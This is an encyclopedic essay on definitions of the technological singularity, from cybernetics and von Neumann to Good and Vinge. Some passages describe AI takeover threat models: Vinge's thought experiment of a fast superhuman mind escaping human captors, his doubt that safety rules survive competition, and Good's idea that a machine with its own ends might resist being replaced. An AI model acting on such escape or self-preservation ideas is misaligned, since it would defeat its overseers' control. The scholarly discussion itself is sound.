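# The technological singularity defined by machine autonomy: world models, computation and feedback

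## What a technological singularity is, and the parts of the definition

The technological singularity is a hypothetical transition after which people no longer direct technological change and can no longer predict it. In most accounts, artificial intelligence (AI) causes the transition: machines take over the improvement of technology, including themselves, and soon improve it faster than any human can follow. Authors disagree about whether the defining feature is the speed of change, the failure of prediction, or runaway growth in machine intelligence. The singularity can also be defined by the kind of machine that would cause it, based on what the machine contains and how little it depends on people.

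### Where the word comes from

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function loses some regular property that it has elsewhere. The function 1/x is smooth everywhere except at zero, where it is undefined, and its size grows without limit as x approaches zero. The function |x|, which removes the minus sign from negative numbers, stays finite near zero but still has a singularity there because its slope jumps from −1 to +1. Physicists use the word for places such as the centre of a black hole, where the equations of general relativity give an infinite density and so can't be used to predict what happens.

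Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and science-fiction writer who introduced the term for technology, drew on its meanings in mathematics and physics. His conference slides, *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, describe a mathematical singularity as the loss of some regularity, "not necessarily a place where anything becomes infinite", and a physical one as a place where the rules change and what lies beyond is harder to know. He also listed another reason for using the term, followed by a smiley: "the apocalyptic endpoint of radical optimism".

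Some later definitions again require infinity. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) separates weak from strong definitions and prefers the strong kind, under which some measure of machine intelligence has to go to infinity. The reason is practical. Anyone who dates the singularity to the day when machines are a thousand times as intelligent as people has to defend both the number and the way of measuring, and two modellers who choose different numbers will get different dates from the same curve. A quantity that goes to infinity passes every finite threshold, so modellers don't have to agree on one.

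This is a demanding standard, and exponential growth fails it. A quantity that doubles every year becomes enormous, but it is finite on every date in the calendar. To reach infinity on a particular date (a finite-time singularity), the doublings themselves have to come faster and faster. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, quotes an example that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky published in 1996. Computing speed doubles with every two years of designers' work, and the designers are programs that run on the computers they design. The first doubling takes two years. The programs now run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and the total is

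2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4 years,

a span that holds infinitely many doublings. Chalmers grants that known physics rules out the infinite part. He thinks the name is still tolerable for a process that climbs far above the human level before it meets physical limits.

### Three readings

Most uses of the word "singularity" have one of three meanings, which Yudkowsky distinguished in 2007. These meanings are less compatible than their shared name suggests.

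On the accelerating-change reading, technology has been speeding up for a very long time and the singularity is the period when the speed becomes extreme. The inventor Ray Kurzweil is the usual representative of this reading. According to the philosopher Vincent Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Kurzweil started from the doubling of computing power roughly every two years since 1970 and arrived at a singularity in 2045. Erden (2025), in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, similarly defines the singularity as a period when major breakthroughs come so quickly that the human condition changes fundamentally within a single lifetime. On this reading, the singularity can continue an existing trend without a sudden break. Erden traces that trend back through the Industrial Revolution to the start of evolution, and regards the infinity as an idealisation.

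Vinge himself emphasized the limit to prediction. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) called the event "a point where our models must be discarded". The closest comparison he found was the rise of humankind among the animals. He thought science-fiction writers had met the problem first, because their job was to extrapolate. They had once been able to extrapolate millions of years ahead, but now they faced "an opaque wall across the future".

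The intelligence-explosion reading goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that designing machines is one of the things intelligent people do. A machine that outdoes people at every intellectual task can therefore design a better machine than they can. That machine can design a better one still, and human intelligence falls far behind. This mechanism is called recursive self-improvement, in which a system's improvements also increase its ability to make further improvements. Chalmers takes the intelligence explosion as the core sense of "singularity", and it requires neither infinite quantities nor faster chips.

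### Human level, superintelligence and singularity

Chalmers defines three levels of machine intelligence relative to humans. AI is at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. A machine could stay at any of these levels indefinitely. The singularity, by contrast, is an event. Müller gives the order in which it would happen: systems reach human level, they develop systems that surpass it, those systems quickly improve themselves or build better ones, and humans lose control of development. On Good's reading, there would be no singularity if people built a superintelligence that only proved theorems and never worked on machine design.

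The AI researcher Paul Rosenbloom (2023), in *Defining and Explorting the Intelligence Space*, has an unusually exact version, which works by counting a being's distance from nature. Humans are at zero. A machine that humans create is artificial to the first degree, a machine that this machine creates is artificial to the second, and a machine that modifies its own architecture also moves up a degree. His "intelligence singularity" occurs when an artificial being has superhuman intelligence and creates further degrees, each better than the last, by a percentage that never falls. If the gain starts at a fraction g per generation, then n generations multiply intelligence by at least

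(1 + g)ⁿ,

which is where the exponential comes from. The formula counts generations, however, and says nothing about how many years each one takes. Rosenbloom also doubts that the process would get far. It is not clear to him that there is enough headroom above the human level for more than a small number of degrees.

### A definition by parts

These readings describe what happens but barely describe the machine itself. A definition by parts starts from the machine. On this definition, a technological singularity occurs when an artificial system, acting autonomously and independently of people, represents the world, computes over that representation, and feeds the results back into both the world and the representation. The definition therefore has three components (representation, computation and feedback) and two properties (autonomy and independence). No author seems to have stated all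 five together, so the definition is best treated as a composite of several people's ideas.

Vinge uses both representation and computation to explain why humans outpaced the animals. Natural selection tries things out in the world itself, which is slow. Humans "internalize the world", run through what-ifs in their heads, and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines would run the same simulations even faster. This kind of internal representation, which a system can use to predict the results of actions, is a world model. *The Advent of Technological Singularity* (2019) explicitly describes a feedback loop in which an artificial entity improves itself recursively until the effects almost certainly pass beyond human control.

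The systems biologist Pavel Kraikivski emphasizes autonomy in *Seeding the Singularity for A.I.* (2019). He would limit the human role to writing the initial rules and supplying the first computers. He thinks growth could begin from an intelligence comparable to that of bacteria, provided that the program can learn, acquire new kinds of skill and copy itself. Superhuman intelligence would then be a result of autonomous growth rather than a condition for starting it. Kraikivski proposes computer experiments but reports no results, so his proposal shows how someone might separate autonomy from intelligence, but not that the separation works in practice.

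According to *An interdisciplinary conceptual study of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), a machine could become independent if it had a renewable or built-in source of energy, or the means to find, extract and work its own resources. The study concluded that no machine of its time met this standard.

Erden's account comes closest to the full definition. An agent with a more accurate model of its environment can act more effectively and can alter the environment to suit its goals, much as people make tools. Better behaviour and better tools give it access to knowledge it could not reach before. In Erden's example, an agent that needs information about a distant place has to find or build transport. The new knowledge improves the model, and the cycle can then repeat with the improved model. Erden also conceives of advanced AI as the autonomous coordinator of industrial and digital processes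 in general. The account does not include independence from human control, since Erden goes on to discuss how people could keep control. It also requires the system to take in new knowledge without losing the old. Erden argued in 2025 that the neural networks of the day could not do this, because training on a new task overwrites what the network learned earlier.

### A thermostat, a chess program and a chip factory

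An old-fashioned thermostat has a rudimentary form of all three components. The bend of a metal strip represents the room's temperature, and the computation is a comparison between that bend and the setting on the dial. The feedback is a loop in which the heater warms the air, the air warms the strip, and the strip switches off the heater. Engineers call this negative feedback because the loop counteracts deviations from a target. The strip registers only the current temperature, and nothing in the device can predict how cold the room would get if somebody opened a window, so the thermostat has a representation but no world model. It is autonomous in a limited sense, since it runs all winter without attention but at a temperature that a person chose. It is not independent, because people supply the heating and replace the strip when it breaks. Its design also stays the same however many winters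 it runs.

A chess program has a world model limited to chess. It stores the position and the rules, which let it work out the board after any move and reply. Its computation is a search through those possibilities. It gets feedback when the opponent moves and it updates the position. A program with fixed rules for judging positions has no other feedback, so it plays its thousandth game no better than its first. A program that learns by playing against itself also uses the results of its games to adjust its judgement, and better judgement produces better games to learn from. This is positive feedback, in which a change leads to more change in the same direction. The improvement eventually levels off because there is only so much to learn about chess, and the program does not redesign its learning procedure or its processor. It chooses its own moves, but people set its task and supply its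 hardware and electricity.

A chip factory that designed its own successor would be an example of recursive self-improvement. Its software would hold a model of how transistors and its own production lines work. The factory would search that model for a better chip and a better line, build both, test the chips, correct the model where the tests contradicted it, and then run its software on the new chips to design the next generation. It would still have plenty of negative feedback, for instance in the furnaces, which must hold their temperature as a thermostat holds a room's. But the larger loop would be positive and would act on the factory's own ability to design, because faster chips would allow a wider search, which would find still faster chips. The thermostat has no recursive self-improvement, and the self-taught chess program has it only within its game.

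Even so, positive feedback does not guarantee an explosion. If the first new generation of chips is 10 per cent faster than the old, the next 8 per cent faster than that, and the next 6.4 per cent, with each gain four-fifths of the one before, the chips keep improving for ever but never exceed about 1.6 times their original speed. If the gains held steady at 10 per cent, there would be no such ceiling. Yudkowsky's four-year sum also depends on every stage of the work, including the physical stages, speeding up along with the designers. If each generation needs a further three months for etching, testing and installation, which faster thinking cannot shorten, the total time is no longer limited to four years. The factory settles into one doubling roughly every three months. That is very fast, but the growth is exponential, so it would not be a singularity under the strong definition.

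Whether the factory is autonomous depends on which decisions humans make. If engineers set the goals for each generation and approve each design, the factory is an elaborate tool. Müller notes that autonomy in the technical sense comes in degrees and is relative to human control. Stronger senses would require the factory to choose its own ends. If the factory ran without engineers, it would be autonomous but not independent, because it would still draw power from the grid, buy wafers and spare parts from suppliers, and operate under a permit that an official could withdraw. To be independent, it would need its own power station, mines, refineries and repair shops, and it would have to be able to operate without anyone's permission.

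The five parts don't specify a level of intelligence or a speed. A self-sufficient factory that took a century to build each successor would meet every condition, even if people could easily forecast its progress. Vinge would not have called it a singularity, because he saw superhuman intelligence as the essence of the concept. Anyone who defends the five-part definition must either accept the slow factory as a singularity or give a reason to think that a machine with all five parts would not stay slow.

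## 1943 to 1970: feedback, internal models and machines that build machines

Most of the five-part definition comes from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, and from the early theory of computing. In the 1940s researchers worked out, as separate problems, what a machine needs to pursue a goal and what it needs to build another machine.

### Purpose as feedback

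During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a predictor for anti-aircraft guns that would use tracking data to calculate where an aircraft would be when a shell reached it. In *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Pickering traces one of the field's founding essays, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), to this work. Wiener and Bigelow wrote the essay with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth.

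The essay defines purpose by an object's behaviour rather than its internal workings. Behaviour is purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation to something else. A clock runs in an orderly way, but its movement has no such final condition. A gun serves the purpose of whoever fires it, but hitting something is not part of how the gun itself works. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism does behave purposefully, because the error between its course and the target controls its steering. This is negative feedback, and Rosenblueth and colleagues held that all purposeful behaviour needs it in some form. A snake striking at a frog moves too fast to correct its aim, but it still needs a signal from the frog before it starts.

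The essay treats positive feedback mainly as a fault. If a light-seeking machine overshoots its target, the error signal turns it back. If it then overshoots further in the other direction, the swings grow until it misses altogether. The essay compares this to patients with damage to the cerebellum, whose hands shake more and more widely as they bring a glass of water to their lips. Theorists of the singularity later described positive feedback as what drives the whole process.

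The definition also does not specify who chose the goal. A torpedo steers towards whatever its makers built it to detect, so it has a purpose in the cybernetic sense but no goal autonomy, the ability to choose or revise its own goals.

Some purposeful behaviour involves prediction. An amoeba follows the source it reacts to, whereas a cat runs towards where the mouse is going to be. Rosenblueth and colleagues called this first-order prediction. Throwing a stone at a moving target is second-order, since the thrower has to foresee the paths of both the target and the stone. They suggested that humans may differ from other mammals partly in the order of prediction that their nervous systems allow. But a theory that ignores internal structure can't explain what in the cat does the predicting.

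The Cambridge psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed an answer in the same year, in *The Nature of Explanation*. He suggested that thought uses a small-scale model of external reality. In his account, the nervous system translates outside events into internal symbols, derives further symbols from them, and translates the results back into action or expectation. The model doesn't have to look like the thing it represents, as long as its parts are related in the same way. Craik's example was Kelvin's tide predictor, which models the tides with pulleys and wheels. An animal with such a model could try out several actions in its head and respond to a danger before it arrived. Craik's hypothesis is close to the modern idea of a world model, but he did not prove that a brain must work this way.

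### Von Neumann's self-reproducing automaton

In his 1948 lecture *General and Logical Theory of Automata*, John von Neumann asked whether a machine could build a copy of itself. He started from Alan Turing's universal machine, which can imitate any other computing machine if given a description of it. Turing's machines produce only marks on a tape, but von Neumann wanted machines that produce other machines, so he imagined a reservoir containing large numbers of floating elementary parts, of about a dozen kinds.

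His design has three working components. The constructor, A, takes a description of any machine and builds that machine from the floating parts. The copier, B, takes any description and makes a second one like it. The controller, C, runs the other two in order:

1. C makes A build the machine that the description specifies.
2. C makes B copy the description.
3. C inserts the copy into the new machine.
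4. C separates the new machine from the old one and sets it loose.

The three components together form a machine, D, and I(D) is a description of D. If D receives I(D), A builds another D, B copies I(D), and C joins them. The result is a second D + I(D), which can do the same.

The machine therefore uses its description twice. The constructor follows the description as a set of instructions, while the copier duplicates it without acting on it. Without the copying, the offspring would have no description and could build nothing. A could not build the offspring complete with its description from instructions alone, because the description would have to include a description of itself, and so on without end. Copying avoids this regress because I(D) describes only D, which is complete before I(D) exists, and B can copy any description, whatever it contains.

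Von Neumann compared the description to a gene and the copier's work to the duplication of genetic material, though he thought a real gene probably holds only general cues. A random change to the part that describes D will usually stop reproduction. The description can also specify an additional machine, F, so that the automaton makes both a copy of itself and an F. A change to the part that describes F alters F, but the automaton can still reproduce. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machines, credits this work with the first self-reproducing machine also meant for general-purpose manufacturing.

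Von Neumann also concluded that machines below some minimum level of complexity, which he called "complication", can probably build only machines simpler than themselves. Above that level, machines can reproduce themselves or even build more complicated ones. He gave no figure for the level, but his construction shows that machines don't always build simpler ones, because D + I(D) produces its equal.

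It is less clear how a machine would produce something better than itself. The constructor can build a machine larger than itself, but only from a description that is presumably larger still. The added complexity comes from the description, and in von Neumann's scheme a new description comes either from outside or from a random change. A machine that improved itself recursively would have to work out the better description itself.

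Von Neumann also applied the idea of minimum levels to computers, in lectures that Arthur Burks published after his death in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966). The largest computer at the time, the ENIAC, had about 20,000 vacuum tubes, while the brain has an estimated 10 billion neurons. He rounded the difference to a factor of a million. Since a tube worked about 5,000 times faster than a neuron, he calculated that the brain could do about 200 times as much in an hour as the ENIAC. He thought even this was too generous to the computer, because the number of possible relations between components grows with the square of their number, and a machine below a certain complexity can't do some things at all. On this view, faster components alone would not make up for a lack of complexity.

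### Ulam's report of a singularity

Von Neumann is also the source, at second hand, of an early use of "singularity" for the effects of technology. After he died in 1957, his friend Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and changes in human life in an obituary for the American Mathematical Society, *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958). Ulam wrote that these seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form.

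The sentence is Ulam's paraphrase, and it does not make clear which of the two men introduced the word. Ulam had already used the same wording in the draft he sent to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer on 30 December 1957. That draft survives with the letters of Oppenheimer and Ulam (1958).

In the obituary, this sentence comes just after Ulam reports von Neumann's worry that civilisation might stop valuing abstract science and that "entirely different things may occupy the human mind in the future", and just before he describes von Neumann's often ironical habit of putting historical events into mathematical language. Neither passage is about intelligent machines. In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function comes arbitrarily close to every value, instead of growing without limit. That meaning would suit a failure of prediction better than a quantity going to infinity,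 but the obituary doesn't settle whether either man had it in mind. Ulam's report supports the accelerating-change reading of the singularity, and perhaps Vinge's, but not the idea that von Neumann foresaw an intelligence explosion.

### The good regulator theorem

Under Craik's hypothesis, a brain could control behaviour through an internal model. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, tried to prove that successful control requires one. Their regulator is anything that acts on a system to keep the outcome steady. At an airport, for example, the control tower is the regulator, the system includes the positions of the aircraft and the fuel in their tanks, and the outcomes are all the good and bad events that can happen there.

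The theorem rests on four assumptions. The system's states, S, occur with fixed probabilities. The regulator chooses its actions, R, with probabilities that can depend on the state. The state and the action together determine the outcome, Z. Finally, the best regulator is the one that makes the entropy of the outcomes as small as possible:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z).

Entropy measures how spread out the outcomes are. It is zero if the same outcome always occurs, even a bad one, so a heating system that kept a room at a constant 40°C would score as well as one that kept it at 20°C. Under these assumptions, the simplest of the best regulators always takes the same action when the system is in the same state. Its behaviour is a mapping h from S to R, and Conant and Ashby called the regulator a model of the system because its actions are the system's states "as seen through a mapping".

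Suppose the weather makes a room one degree too cold, just right or one degree too hot, each a third of the time. The regulator can add a degree, do nothing or remove a degree. If it never acts, the three outcomes are equally likely and the entropy is about 1.58 bits. If it heats the room on cold days, does nothing on mild days and cools the room on hot days, the temperature is always right and the entropy is zero. Anyone who knows this rule can tell the weather from the regulator's actions alone.

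The proof shows that a regulator with the lowest possible outcome entropy never chooses randomly between actions that lead to different outcomes in the same state. For example, if the regulator cools the room on only half of the hot days, the room is right five times in six and too hot once in six, which gives an entropy of about 0.65 bits. Moving probability from the rarer outcome to the more common one always lowers the entropy, so the regulator would do better by cooling the room on every hot day. The best regulator may still choose randomly between actions that lead to the same outcome, but this gains nothing. Keeping only one action for each state gives a simpler regulator that is just as good and is a mapping from states to actions.

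Conant and Ashby distinguished regulators that react to errors from those that react to the causes of errors. A thermostat acts only after the temperature has changed, so it can't keep the temperature perfectly constant. A cow's brain has a similar reflex, but the cow also senses cold at its skin, so when icy air blows past, its blood temperature rises without falling first. Regulation that reacts to causes could in principle be perfect. Conant and Ashby concluded that a brain must model its environment to be an efficient regulator for survival.

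The conclusion depends on what counts as a model. Suppose the room in the example is perfectly insulated, so that its temperature depends only on the regulator's action. Doing nothing every day then gives an entropy of zero. This rule is still a mapping, because it assigns an action to every kind of weather, but the action is always the same and carries no information about the weather. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) object that the theorem's supposed model can be a constant function like this one. Even when the mapping isn't constant, it gives only the action for each state and doesn't predict what the system will do next. Conant and Ashby were aware of part of the difficulty. They found no natural boundary between models and other things, and admitted that one could make almost any claim true by adjusting the definitions.

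### When an agent must have a world model

Some researchers doubted that intelligent behaviour needs a model. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that a robot can act intelligently by responding to its surroundings without representing them. The term "world model" is also used more loosely now. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists uses ranging from models of how an environment changes to video generators, and notes that a model need only capture the properties relevant to its purpose.

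Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind defined a world model strictly, as an estimate of transition probabilities. A transition probability is the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. They proved that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must contain such an estimate.

The proof assumes an environment with a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and at least two possible actions. The probability that an action leads from one state to another does not change over time, and the agent can observe the full state. Each goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, such as reaching a place and then pressing a switch, or a choice between such sequences. The agent may be imperfect, but for every goal its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its maximum failure rate.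 The proof does not depend on how the agent works or how it was trained.

An observer can recover the model by giving the agent a series of either-or goals. For example, a delivery robot presses a lift button 100 times, returning to its starting place after each attempt, and the observer wants to know how often the lift comes. The robot must commit, through its actions, to either "at most r times" or "more than r times", and it achieves its goal if it is right. A competent robot might choose "more than" when r is 10 and "at most" when r is 95. The observer raises r step by step, and if the robot switches at about 70, the lift comes about 70 per cent of the time. A perfect agent switches at the median number of successes. An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, but the limit on its failure rate also limits how far off the switch can be.

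The difference between the recovered probability and the true one is at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

With P = 0.7, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.07. Making the goals 100 times deeper reduces it to about 0.007. Even an agent that often fails must have an accurate model if it can handle long enough sequences. At δ = 0.9, the agent may succeed only a tenth as often as a perfect agent, but goals of depth 1,001 still reduce the bound to about 0.065.

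Rare events are an exception. For a transition that happens once in a thousand tries, with n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.005, five times the probability. A highly capable agent could therefore have almost no information about how likely that event is.

Short-sighted agents don't need a world model in this sense. If all of an agent's goals depend only on the next state, it only has to know which action is most likely to work. An action that succeeds 60 per cent of the time is the best choice whether the alternative succeeds 50 or 5 per cent of the time. Richens and colleagues proved that such an agent's behaviour can't be used to put any useful limit on the individual transition probabilities, even if the agent always chooses perfectly.

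They also tested the method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Agents trained for longer could handle deeper goals, but every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. A simplified version of the recovery method still produced a model with a low average error, which fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n. This suggests that good average performance may be enough in practice, though a 20-state environment is far simpler than a factory or a city.

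The theorem avoids the objection to Conant and Ashby because the agent has to meet many different goals. An agent that did the same thing every time would fail most of them. The result is still only about the information an agent contains, and Richens and colleagues do not claim that the agent uses its model to plan. An enormous table listing the right action for every goal and history would also count as containing a model, because an observer could extract the probabilities from it. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment, and weakens the conditions so that goals built from only two different sub-goals are enough.

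### Fixed agents and ready-made parts

None of these theorems requires the agent to improve. Conant and Ashby's regulator is a fixed rule, which changes only if the statistics of the system drift. An agent that meets every condition set by Richens and colleagues could have a perfect model of its environment and never build or learn anything more. Their result also suggests a limit on how fast an agent can learn. An agent can't reliably handle long tasks in a world it can't model, so when it lacks the knowledge in advance, it has to learn by acting. Richens and colleagues point out that the speed of interaction with the environment limits this learning, much as etching time limits the chip factory.

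The theorems also don't cover where the agent gets its energy or who repairs it. Von Neumann's automaton comes closer to independence because it reproduces without an engineer. But it takes ready-made parts from the reservoir, and for a physical version, someone or something would have to manufacture them. Some later authors made this requirement part of the test for a singularity.

The automaton also has no world model. It contains a description of itself but none of its surroundings, and none of C's four steps checks whether the new machine works. To improve by design, it would need something that could predict how a different machine would perform and write the description for a better one. Von Neumann left that work to people or to chance mutations. In 1965, I. J. Good argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine could do it.

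## 1965 to 1998: the intelligence explosion and the limit of prediction

In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, I. J. Good (1959) already expected an "explosion" once people set a good enough machine to work on designing a better one. The famous version is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, where Good (1965) turned the idea into a short argument.

### Good's argument in steps

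1. An ultraintelligent machine is a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of these activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

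Step 3 is plausible. The first ultraintelligent machine is presumably the best that human designers can build, so a machine that far surpasses them at design should be able to build a better one. But the definition compares the machine with any one person, and developing a computer takes a great many people. A machine that outdoes any single engineer might still not outdo ten thousand of them working together. Good partly answered this in an earlier essay, suggesting that several machines could communicate closely enough to act as one, without the slow speech that delays human committees.

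Step 4 has a larger gap. A series of ever better machines can level off, as the chip factory's successive generations did when each gain was smaller than the last. Even if it never levels off, its speed depends on how quickly the design problems get harder. Suppose each machine is a times as good at design as the one before, each redesign is d times as hard as the one before, and the first takes a year. After n redesigns, the next one takes

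(d/a)ⁿ years.

Suppose each machine is twice as good a designer as the last (a = 2). If the redesigns are all equally hard (d = 1), they take a year, six months, three months and so on, and infinitely many of them fit into two years. If each is twice as hard as the last, the added skill and difficulty cancel out, so every redesign takes a year and growth is exponential. If each is three times as hard, they take 1, 1.5 and 2.25 years, and the doublings keep slowing down. Good's first three steps hold in all of these cases, but a runaway in the strong sense requires growing returns, meaning that ability grows faster than difficulty, which the definition of an ultraintelligent machine doesn't guarantee. Chalmers later restated the argument with its hidden premises written out.

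Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, came closer to supplying the missing premise. He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. At many times the expense, people could then probably build one with the latent intelligence of a human baby, and a "further small percentage increase in cost" would take them to the baby Newton and beyond. If that is right, small additions to a machine produce large gains in intelligence near the human level. But Good gave no evidence for the percentage, and in a note he raised the possibility that a brain above a certain size might be impossible to organise, just as businesses and countries can grow too large.

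Good also allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, although he thought it "odds on" that there was none. He used "explosive" to mean development far faster than any science had ever seen, a standard that steady exponential growth could meet. In 1962 he guessed that all this would happen in 1978. By 1965 he claimed only that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built within the twentieth century.

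### Who directs Good's machine

The machine in Good's 1962 essay does the intellectual work, but people direct it. They educate it, teach it how it is built and then ask it to design a larger and more economical machine. It has operational autonomy, meaning that it can carry out tasks without step-by-step direction, but it does not need to choose its goals or survive without human support. Good also briefly considered a machine with ends of its own. Such a machine might selfishly not want to design a much better one to replace it, so he proposed letting it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. He also thought it desirable that there should eventually be only one such machine, under the control of the United Nations.

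The proviso about docility affects only step 5. A disobedient machine could still set off an explosion, but people could not safely leave the inventing to it. The proviso is also awkward because the machine itself has to explain how to control it, so people would have to trust its advice before they had any other way to control it. In 1959 Good thought the result could be Utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem. He thought the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

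### Vinge's four routes

Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, thought Good had captured the essence of the runaway but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. Vinge argued that people could no more use an ultraintelligent machine as a tool than a rabbit or a chimpanzee can use a person as one.

Vinge also dropped the assumption that the superhuman intelligence has to be a machine. He listed four ways in which it might arise:

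- Computers could become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, could "wake up" as superhuman entities.
- Links between people and computers could become so close that the users would count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists could find ways to improve the human intellect.

He expected one of them to succeed within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

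Vinge grouped networks and interfaces under the name intelligence amplification (IA). He thought IA was very likely easier to achieve than pure AI, because the hardest development problems have already been solved in humans. Even in 1993, he wrote, a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test. He proposed letting teams of humans and computers into chess tournaments, and speculated about a connection to the optic nerve that might carry a million bits per second. He had hoped that IA would be clearly safer, but he wasn't convinced. Amplified individuals could form a sinister elite, and because humans have evolved to treat competition as deadly, a mind built from scratch might be more benign.

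The five-part definition fits these routes poorly. An amplified person is not independent of people, and neither is a network whose users do some of its thinking. Improving the human brain by biological means need not involve an artificial system. Vinge would call the result a singularity in every case, so his concept is broader than the definition, which clearly covers only the awakened computer. A defender could reply that "people" means unamplified people, and that a group of amplified people might well act without them. IA would then fit the definition, but the system would include the amplified people, so autonomy would no longer mean the absence of human judgement.

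### Faster simulation and the locked house

Vinge argued for a rapid transition by analogy with evolution. He expected simulation in computers to be much faster than simulation in brains, just as simulation in brains had been much faster than natural selection. The argument holds only as far as the simulation is accurate. If a designer's model of a material is wrong, a faster computer produces wrong answers sooner, and the designer still needs laboratory tests to find the error.

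Vinge's argument that nobody could safely confine a superhuman machine also relies heavily on speed. He asked readers to imagine being locked in their homes with limited data access to the outside, while their captors think a million times more slowly than they do. One week for the captors would be about 19,000 years for the prisoner, who would surely find a way out. Vinge called such a mind weakly superhuman because it is only a human mind running fast. A strongly superhuman mind would differ from a human one in quality. He suggested that a dog's mind could run for a thousand years without arriving at any human insight.

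The thought experiment is about the machine's ability to leave, and assumes that it wants to, as a human prisoner would. It therefore assumes the goal autonomy that Good hoped to avoid by giving machines the aim of serving people. Vinge doubted that built-in rules would help, because he thought that rules strict enough to work would make a machine clearly less able than its unrestricted rivals, and that human competition would then favour the dangerous ones.

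### A mechanism and an effect on observers

Good's intelligence explosion takes place within a series of machines, so detecting it would require measuring how good each machine is at designing the next. Vinge's singularity is caused by superhuman intelligence, but he named it for its effect on human observers, whose old models stop working. It would be detected by comparing forecasts with events. Good expected something similar. He thought an explosion would transform society "in an unimaginable way", and he declined to guess what principles later machines would use in their designs. But he treated this unpredictability as a consequence of the explosion, not as part of its definition.

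An intelligence explosion and a limit on prediction can each occur without the other. If a series of machines that followed human instructions produced faster and faster chips, people might forecast their speed from a curve without understanding any of the designs. That would be Good's explosion, but much of its outcome would be predictable. Prediction could also fail without any superhuman machine, for instance after a war or the collapse of a government.

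The economist Robin Hanson tried to clarify Vinge's concept of the singularity. For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (1998), he invited 34 people, including Good, to comment on it. Thirteen did, but Good was not one of them. Vinge replied to each, and an open discussion followed on an email list from 6 to 20 September.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom separated three claims that Vinge seemed to combine: that superintelligence will arise, that progress will become extremely fast, and that what follows is unpredictable. He accepted that the first two might be true but doubted the third. He argued that if nothing could be known about the world after a singularity, nobody would have a reason to try to make it go well, because nobody could foresee the results of present actions. He thought people might be able to predict a good deal of what the first superintelligence would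 do from the values of whoever built it. Michael Nielsen, a quantum theorist, added that physics and the theory of computation already set limits on any intelligence. Hanson thought the future gets gradually harder to predict the further ahead one looks, as it always has, with no point at which prediction suddenly becomes impossible.

Vinge conceded much of this. He now claimed only that superhuman intelligence is plausible within a few more years of technical progress, and that it would bring forms of progress that are "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. His intuition was still that superhumans would be unknowable, but he admitted that he had no decisive argument for this stronger claim. He had also come to take seriously the possibility of a superhuman whose conscious part was no deeper than a person's but was supported by extraordinarily good unconscious intuition.

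The milder wording made the claim easier to defend but much less informative. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, said that it was hard to object to. Nine days later, in the discussion among Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), he concluded that Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes will come when there are superhumans.

An effect on observers depends on who is observing. In the same discussion, Michael Lorrey argued that the singularity is a horizon that nobody ever reaches, since people who become more intelligent can also see further ahead. Vinge agreed that someone who became greater than human would see it more as a horizon. He kept the word "singularity" because he expected a change about as large as the difference between a chimpanzee and a human, and because "horizon" suggests that the traveller stays the same person. Damien Sullivan suggested that the singularity had already happened,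 since companies and markets make things, such as a Boeing 747, that no single person fully understands. If intelligence made up partly of people counts, as it does on two of Vinge's routes, Sullivan's suggestion is hard to rule out without saying how sudden or how large the change has to be.

### Infrastructure and speed

Independence came up only briefly. The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford objected that every singularity meets some resistance, because equipment breaks down and power fails. Those who passed through a singularity would still need physical support, and they would have to deal with everyone else to command physical power. Vinge replied that they would probably soon have their own infrastructure and would not depend much on the people left behind. He did not explain how they would get this infrastructure, although his picture of a superhuman world beyond human control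 depends on it.

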